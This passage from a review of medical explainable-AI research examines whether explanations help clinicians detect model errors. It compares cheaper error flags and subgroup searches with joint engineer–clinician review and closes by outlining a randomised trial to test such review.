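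A higher average accuracy is weak evidence that clinicians can detect errors. A better test is to compare how often they follow correct advice with how often they follow wrong advice. An explanation helps them detect errors if it widens the gap between the two.

### What explanations add to predictions

Many studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Nicolson and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, as did two other studies.

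He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 patients, first without help, then with a recommended dose, and finally with an explanation of the dose too. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses. The other study, of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans, is one of 51 covered by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

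| Study | Measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, 10 clinicians | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, 8 clinicians | Average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all three studies, adding explanations as the final step was followed by a small improvement that was not statistically significant. Explanations may have a modest benefit that these studies were too small to confirm. Because they always came last, practice could also account for some of the improvement.

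Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the ultrasound study, one participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some became less accurate when they saw explanations. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues found no characteristic known beforehand, including age and clinical experience, that predicted who would benefit.

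### Written reasons from a language model

The most favourable recent result comes from a study of written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each, every case with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

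Clinicians were 12.2 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than when working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare diagnosis increased accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the bare diagnosis, though the interval (0.3 to 14.2) barely excludes zero.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, or as its first choice when it gave a list, only partly support this.

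| Model's answer | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation.

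Some of the gain came from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%). One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another, restricted to cases in which all three kinds of answer were right or all were wrong, found no significant effect, but it is inconclusive because the restriction also removed many of the cases in which the format could have made a difference.

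In the second row of the table, where the step-by-step reasoning was faulty but the diagnosis was correct, radiologists agreed with the model 94.0% of the time. Agreeing was sensible because they were trying to diagnose the patient. Someone reviewing the model for right answers reached for wrong reasons has to object to the reasoning even when the diagnosis is correct, and this experiment did not ask anyone to do that.

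The poor result for the list is surprising because doctors often work from lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others. The model also made different mistakes in each format, and its mistakes in the list may have been harder to spot.

### Explanations that readers like

In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% of 33 participants agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The paper describes all 33 as physicians, but 15% were medical students. The participants rated eight ways of explaining a diagnosis made from an image and saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each.

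Across all the methods, participants trusted half of the false diagnoses. The paper doesn't report how many they trusted without an explanation, so this figure doesn't show whether explanations increased or reduced over-reliance. An explanation people like is not enough to prevent errors. Participants gave the highest ratings to a box drawn around the abnormality combined with a written report, but with this method, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

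The same contrast appears on a larger scale in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. It counts how many imaging studies found a benefit on each measure:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 (33%) |

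Only the six studies in the last row directly address whether clinicians notice a wrong prediction. In one, clinicians accepted the model's prediction in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In another, which involved 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations made breast cancer diagnosis less accurate. The two studies that found a benefit were designed to make clinicians question the model, one of them by presenting contrasting explanations. In one of the two, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

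The evidence in the row on diagnostic decisions is weaker than it looks. The 23 positive studies include the neurosurgeon study, in which accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but almost all of that gain came from the model's prediction rather than its explanation. The studies are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. In the only one that tested a system live, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw its predictions and heat maps.

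As with Brown and colleagues' ratings, higher trust does not mean that clinicians detect errors better. In a study by He and colleagues, confidence in the insulin doses rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10 with explanations, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Faulty explanations of sensible advice

He and colleagues also tested what happens when an explanation is wrong. For 10 cases, they shuffled the inputs and their contributions so that the reasons made no medical sense, and specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations could be true by chance. The clinicians still saw the model's real dose recommendations and didn't know that the explanations were false.

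False explanations reduced or reversed the system's benefit, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that clinicians do read explanations made of named inputs. They may have read these more closely than the Michigan clinicians looked at heat maps.

It is harder to tell whether the nonsensical explanations fooled the clinicians, because He and colleagues used a benefit score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. The score could fall because a doctor noticed that the reasons were nonsense and became less confident, or because a doctor believed them and changed a good dose. Suspicion would have been the right response for someone reviewing the model. The experiment also left the recommended doses unchanged, so it did not test whether an explanation helps clinicians catch a wrong dose.

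The way the team produced its normal explanations is a bigger concern for joint review. Engineers and three specialists worked together until the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. The software chose the contributions by minimising a sum of this form:

mismatch with the model + λ × conflict with medical rules

The first term measures fidelity, and the second penalises explanations that doctors would find implausible, such as one in which a drop in blood sugar leads to a higher insulin dose. The larger λ is, the more fidelity the software will give up to avoid such explanations. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5% before the changes.

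The changes affected the explanations but not the model. If the model does raise the dose when blood sugar falls, the people best able to recognise this as a fault may not see it in the final explanations. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was useful because nobody had corrected it before the doctors saw it. Clinicians can help engineers make explanations easier to read, but reviewers need to see the implausible parts.

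### Local and global explanations compared

Most of these experiments used only local explanations. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared local and global explanations in a study of 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI assistant. The local explanations highlighted the relevant part of the image. The explanations they called global showed images from earlier patients, which is closer to an example-based explanation than to a description of the whole model.

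When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with earlier images. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Highlighting made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, but neither type of explanation reliably helped them reject wrong advice.

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems*, asked people to imagine being patients whose first diagnosis from an AI system turned out to be wrong. Local explanations made them more satisfied while the system was revising its diagnosis. A global explanation at the start had no immediate effect on satisfaction, but it later made them feel they understood the system better. The findings are useful for communicating with patients, but they don't show whether a clinician would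 notice an error.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to joint review in what it showed clinicians. Twenty oncologists, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assessed 10 patients about to receive immunotherapy. They predicted whether each patient's cancer would at least remain stable, first from the patient's data alone and then with a model's prediction and both global and local SHAP explanations. They had video tutorials on how to read both kinds of explanation.

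The oncologists' accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and their sensitivity rose from 72% to 87%. Since none of them saw the prediction without explanations, the prediction alone may have caused the improvement. They also did little to distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Overall, they adopted 74.5% of correct suggestions, while lung cancer specialists followed 72.2% of incorrect ones and non-specialists followed 63.6%. Training and a global explanation were evidently not enough to make the oncologists selective, and specialists were no better at rejecting incorrect suggestions.

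Agreement between the specialist and the non-specialist who assessed each patient also rose, from a kappa of 0.11 to 0.48. Both doctors had just seen the same prediction, so they may have agreed because they both followed it. People in a meeting could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

### How far the results apply to a review team

These experiments tested individuals deciding about one patient at a time, mostly without an engineer, a global explanation, training or much time, so the results may not apply to joint review. In the ultrasound study, participants spent an average of about 20 seconds on each image. They also had to decide before knowing the true answer, unlike a team that reviews past errors.

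The poor result in the Michigan trial may not carry over to joint reviews by engineers and clinicians. A clinician might dismiss one heat map that highlights bones as a quirk, but a team that sees 50 of them can discuss the pattern. An engineer could explain what the colours mean and plot the model's average prediction against patients' recorded ages. A sharp rise in predicted pneumonia at 80 would be easy to see, and the team could then check whether pneumonia was really that much more common after that age.

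The objection is much weaker when a hospital wants clinicians to catch a wrong prediction for a current patient, because a doctor on a ward is in nearly the same position as the participants in these experiments and probably has less time to study the explanation. A joint review months earlier can help by warning staff about a specific failure mode, but the evidence gives little reason to expect doctors to discover new ones from explanations while treating patients.

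Other findings probably apply to both settings. The effect of the biased predictions in the Michigan trial is another reason for reviewers to judge each case before seeing the model's output. Clinicians respond to explanations so differently that a team shouldn't rely on one to represent the others. The model may be unsound even if everyone in a meeting finds its explanations clear and convincing, because people in these studies often accepted wrong predictions whose explanations they liked.

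Whether discussion corrects individual mistakes is uncertain, because none of these experiments let participants discuss a case before deciding.

None of these studies directly tested joint review. Prelaj et al. provided both kinds of explanation, but doctors worked individually. He et al. brought engineers and doctors together to improve the explanations, not to find the model's faults. In the EXMOS study, health workers were given global explanations and improved a model on their own.

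In a direct test, teams of engineers and clinicians would review several models, some with planted faults and some without. All teams would see the predictions, patient records and labels, and half would also see global and local explanations. Researchers would count the faults each team found and the sound models it rejected. Both groups would need the same mix of people and the same amount of time. Otherwise, researchers could credit the explanations for faults that a clinician would have found just by reading the records.

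## Whether review adds to cheaper ways of flagging errors

Joint review is worth the engineers' and clinicians' time only if it finds errors that checks requiring less work miss. Those checks include flagging single predictions and searching for groups of patients in whom a model often fails, as Zamanzadeh and colleagues did by training an error tree.

### Flags for single predictions

The simplest flag is the low-confidence rule, which Bernhardt and colleagues found hard to beat. Like AUC, it depends only on how the probabilities are ranked. In their simulation, a model whose probabilities never fell below 0.9 separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a model with accurate probabilities did (both had an AUC of 0.82), though it needed a higher cut-off.

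A trust score compares the new patient with the patients in the training data:

trust score = distance to the nearest patient in any other class / distance to the nearest patient in the predicted class

Suppose the model predicts "healthy", the nearest ill patient is 2 units away and the nearest healthy one is 3 units away. The trust score is 2 divided by 3, or 0.67, and a score below 1 means the closest match belongs to a class other than the predicted one. The neighbour display for preterm infants uses a similar idea, but it measures distance with facts that clinicians chose, while a trust score uses the network's internal values. If those values don't separate the classes well, the score is less reliable. Bernhardt and colleagues found that trust scores did poorly on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with possible pneumonia, apparently for this reason.

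Engineers can also train several versions of a model and flag patients whose predictions differ between versions. This can catch errors that depend on randomness in training, but versions trained on the same data may share a fault. Every version of the pneumonia model, for example, would probably have learned that asthma lowers risk. In the benchmark, averaging three networks made the predictions more accurate but did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to detect.

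Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 past patients with known labels and record, for each, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true class.
2. Sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest, say 0.65.
3. For a new patient, keep every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

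A patient with a 0.80 probability of disease gets the single answer "disease", while one with a probability of 0.55 gets both classes and the hospital refers the case. If new patients resemble the past ones, the set of classes each patient gets will contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average.

That guarantee is an average over all patients, and the error rate is higher among those given a single class. A set with both classes can't be wrong, so if 30% of patients get both and the overall error rate is 10%, about 14% of the single answers are wrong. The average can also hide poor coverage in a subgroup, since 92% coverage in 95% of patients and 52% in the other 5% still averages 90%. In this two-class example, the method flags exactly those patients whose predicted class has a probability of 0.65 or less, so it sets a cut-off for the simple confidence rule but ranks patients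 no better than that rule does.

Bernhardt and colleagues could separate right from wrong predictions with an AUC above 0.75 on all six sets of medical images. However, a cut-off that flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared methods on general images and a wider range of causes of failure, and the simple confidence rule again did best overall. Both benchmarks date from 2022, so newer methods may do better.

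A rule that flags low-confidence predictions will miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. Reviewers might catch some of these errors, but the clinicians in the UK regulator's workshops had nothing to object to in the reasons given for a false alarm made with 97% confidence.

### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers flag 150 of them:

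| | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewers catch 60% of the errors, which sounds useful, but only 40% of their flags are right. If the hospital reverses every flagged prediction, it corrects 60 and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. For a model with two classes:

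change in accuracy = (wrong predictions flagged − correct predictions flagged) / all predictions

Reversing flagged predictions therefore helps only when more than half the flags are right, which is harder to achieve the more accurate the model is. A method that flags 20% of the 900 correct predictions raises 180 false alarms, so even if it also caught all 100 errors, only 36% of its flags would be right. If the model's probabilities are accurate and its threshold is 50%, flagging low-confidence predictions can't be right more than half the time, because even the least certain predictions are at least as likely to be right as wrong. Reviewers can in principle do better, because they may have information about the patient that the model lacks.

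Hospitals are more likely to respond to a flag with another test or a second opinion. In the example, 150 tests would find 60 errors, or one for every 2.5 tests, assuming the test is reliable. If finding an error is worth B and a test costs C, in money and in harm to patients, the flags are worthwhile when:

share of flags that are right > C / B

A hospital might accept ten repeat blood tests to find one missed infection, but not ten operations.

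If the hospital already uses an automatic flag, review helps only by finding errors that the flag misses. Suppose the flag also picks out 150 predictions, 55 of them wrong, and the reviewers had caught 50 of those errors and raised 20 of the same false alarms. Review then finds 10 more errors but requires 80 more tests, or eight per extra error, plus the reviewers' time. None of the reader experiments or audits described so far measured this overlap.

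### Searching for poorly served subgroups

A flag on one patient doesn't explain what went wrong, but a group of failures may. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, searched for such groups in the records of 60,998 hospital stays. Their model predicted which patients would deteriorate outside intensive care, and its overall AUC was 0.986. The search had four steps:

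1. The researchers chose 91 characteristics, including illnesses, age, sex and the route of admission.
2. Software used these to find the tenth of the patients for whom the model was expected to do worst.
3. A second program described those patients in short rules of up to three conditions.
4. The researchers kept the rules that picked out groups with an AUC clearly below that of a baseline model (0.944).

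This produced 13 groups. The model performed worst on a group of 562 patients with anaemia and an unspecified lung disease, for whom the AUC was 0.81. Nine groups depended on a combination of characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them. Adding training data from the worst group largely closed the model's performance gap for that group. The researchers needed clinical judgement only to choose the characteristics, and they used no explanations of the model's predictions.

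Clinicians would still have to decide which flagged groups matter. An older program that tries every pair of characteristics found 748 poorly served groups in the same data, many of them overlapping. In simulated data with a planted fault, this program found the affected group in 95% of trials, compared with 83% for the newer method, though the difference could be due to chance.

A low score may also result from the mix of patients rather than a fault in the model. Ranking people by risk is harder when all of them have sepsis and respiratory failure than when most are fairly well. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of long-term opioid use after surgery that performed much better in Black patients than in White ones. The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics.

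With images, software has to form the groups from the pictures themselves. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a program that clusters images if a general-purpose network produces similar features for them and the classifier gives them similar predictions. On chest X-rays, it found groups in which the classifier was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% in most groups. Breaking the results down by 20 recorded characteristics revealed no group with accuracy that low. When the researchers planted a hospital tag and withheld it from the program, the clusters still revealed how poorly the classifier did on the affected images.

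Their most striking result is less convincing. They found a group of 738 skin lesion photographs on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Just 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. Because cancer is rare in this dataset, most lesions that a classifier calls malignant will be benign. A program that groups images partly by the classifier's predictions could therefore produce such a group without finding any specific fault.

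In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested a similar program on three faults they had planted in chest X-ray classifiers. They linked tubes and other devices with the absence of a pneumothorax, left out most side views of enlarged hearts, and mislabeled 30% of the abnormal frontal images. The table shows how many of a group's ten most typical images had the planted characteristic.

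| What the program used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Images and technical data | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Written reports and technical data | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Technical data | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| No search (all errors together) | 47% | 30% | 67% |

The search helped a great deal with the side views, somewhat with the devices and hardly at all with the wrong labels. These figures overstate its usefulness, because the researchers reported the best of up to five groups, and a hospital that didn't already know the fault could not have told which group was best.

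The program also listed words that were more common in the reports and technical data of misclassified patients. "Tube" and "lateral" pointed directly to the first two faults. For the wrong labels, the word was "portable", which makes sense only to someone who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays. A clinician or radiographer would know this, but a programmer might not.

Some searches find error patterns that a database already records. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that the misclassified chest X-rays its program found were all frontal views for ill patients and all side views for healthy ones. Sorting the errors by view would have been a simpler way to find this pattern. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. Classifier performance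 varied more between these groups than between random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. Engineers can assign a new X-ray to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis. However, neither the patients' characteristics nor the look of the images readily explained the differences between groups, so a clinician would have little to interpret. The classifier also did not always do worse on unusual images, and on one Spanish dataset it did better on them for two of three conditions.

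### Whether people read the groups correctly

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computing students to describe where a model that recognises objects in everyday photographs was failing. For each set of 20 images, the students wrote down what they thought the problem was, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected other images that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

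Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for the better search program, 49% for another and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only the difference between 73% and 35% was statistically significant. The radiologist in the fracture audit found the abnormal hips in roughly the last way, by looking through unsorted errors, so a good search program might have made that work easier.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they matched most of the images. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions based on search programs (61%). Because the programs select errors, they can make a whole category seem error-prone by showing only its failures. The three students who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

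Radiologists read X-rays using expert knowledge that these students didn't need for photographs of broccoli, so the percentages may not carry over. But the result is another reason to test suspected faults on new cases. The experiment also suggests that subgroup search works better as a tool for reviewers than as a replacement, because someone has to work out what the cases in a group have in common.

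### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that rigorous validation protects patients better than explanations of single predictions do. A heat map doesn't show what the model recognised in the highlighted area, so a doctor has to rely on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour. Oakden-Rayner's hip fracture audit used heat maps this way, to look for a tendency across many images.

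*To explain or not to explain?* adds that explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* takes a more moderate view. It finds all current methods somewhat unsatisfactory but still says doctors should be able to work out which factors led to a result.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest defence of explainable AI and answers seven criticisms of it. Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.

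| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Explanations can be wrong or unreliable. | Every technology can fail; use a readable model where possible. |
| Users are biased, for example towards explanations that confirm their beliefs. | Train them. Researchers misuse p-values too, but nobody abandons significance tests for that reason. |
| Nobody can measure objectively how good an explanation is. | This needs more research with users. |
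| Explanations work for the whole model but not for one patient. | This applies mainly to images; a clinician can check a named input such as glucose. |
| Clinical trials, not explanations, show whether a tool works. | Hospitals can have both, and explanations can weed out implausible models before a trial. |
| Patients should not get a less accurate model for the sake of an explanation. | Simple models are often as accurate; decide case by case. |
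| Explanations don't suit every user. | Developers, doctors and regulators need different ones. |

The replies about training and named inputs are reasonable but need evidence. The oncologists in the study by Prelaj and colleagues had both training and named inputs, and still followed most of the model's wrong suggestions.

The reply about trials is stronger, because validation and explanations can expose different faults. Testing the Glasgow readmission model at a second hospital would not have revealed the wrong start date if that hospital had used it too, and no explanation would have shown Stanford that the hip fracture detector needed a different threshold. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much explanations add once a model has been properly tested.

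### A study that could decide the matter

The direct test of joint review outlined earlier could answer that question if it also included automatic flags and teams from a single profession. Each team would have the same amount of time to review the same ten models, six of them faulty and four with no known faults. Some faults would be real ones found in past audits, such as the chest drain problem. The researchers would plant the others and confirm that these changed the models' predictions, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Participants wouldn't know how many models were faulty.

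The researchers would randomly assign teams of four to five arms:

| Arm | Team | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics only | Two engineers, two clinicians | Results overall and for recorded groups |
| Automatic flags | Two engineers, two clinicians | The same, plus patient records, flagged cases and subgroups found by software |
| Clinicians alone | Four clinicians | All of the above, plus global and local explanations |
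| Engineers alone | Four engineers | All of the above, plus global and local explanations |
| Joint review | Two engineers, two clinicians | All of the above, plus global and local explanations |

Comparing joint review with automatic flags would show what the explanations add, because nothing else differs between those arms. Comparing it with the two single-profession arms would show whether mixing the professions helps. The researchers could also score the software's output before any team sees it, to measure how well it performs without people.

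Each team would describe every fault it suspected precisely enough for someone else to identify the affected patients. Assessors who didn't know which arm the team was in would then test each description on new data, as Johnson and colleagues did. They would count the faults found, the sound models rejected, and the suspected faults that turned out not to exist, so that a team couldn't score well by suspecting everything.

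If teams found half the faults with automatic flags and 70% with joint review, each arm would need to review about 90 faulty models for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 15 teams in each arm and 300 people in all. The study would probably need more, because one team's results on different models are not independent. A first study could save money by leaving out the metrics-only and single-profession arms and adding teams to the other two.

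A second part of the trial would cover new patients, whose outcomes the teams don't know. Every team and the simple confidence rule would flag the same number of predictions, say 150 out of 1,000. The researchers would then count the errors that each team caught and the rule missed.
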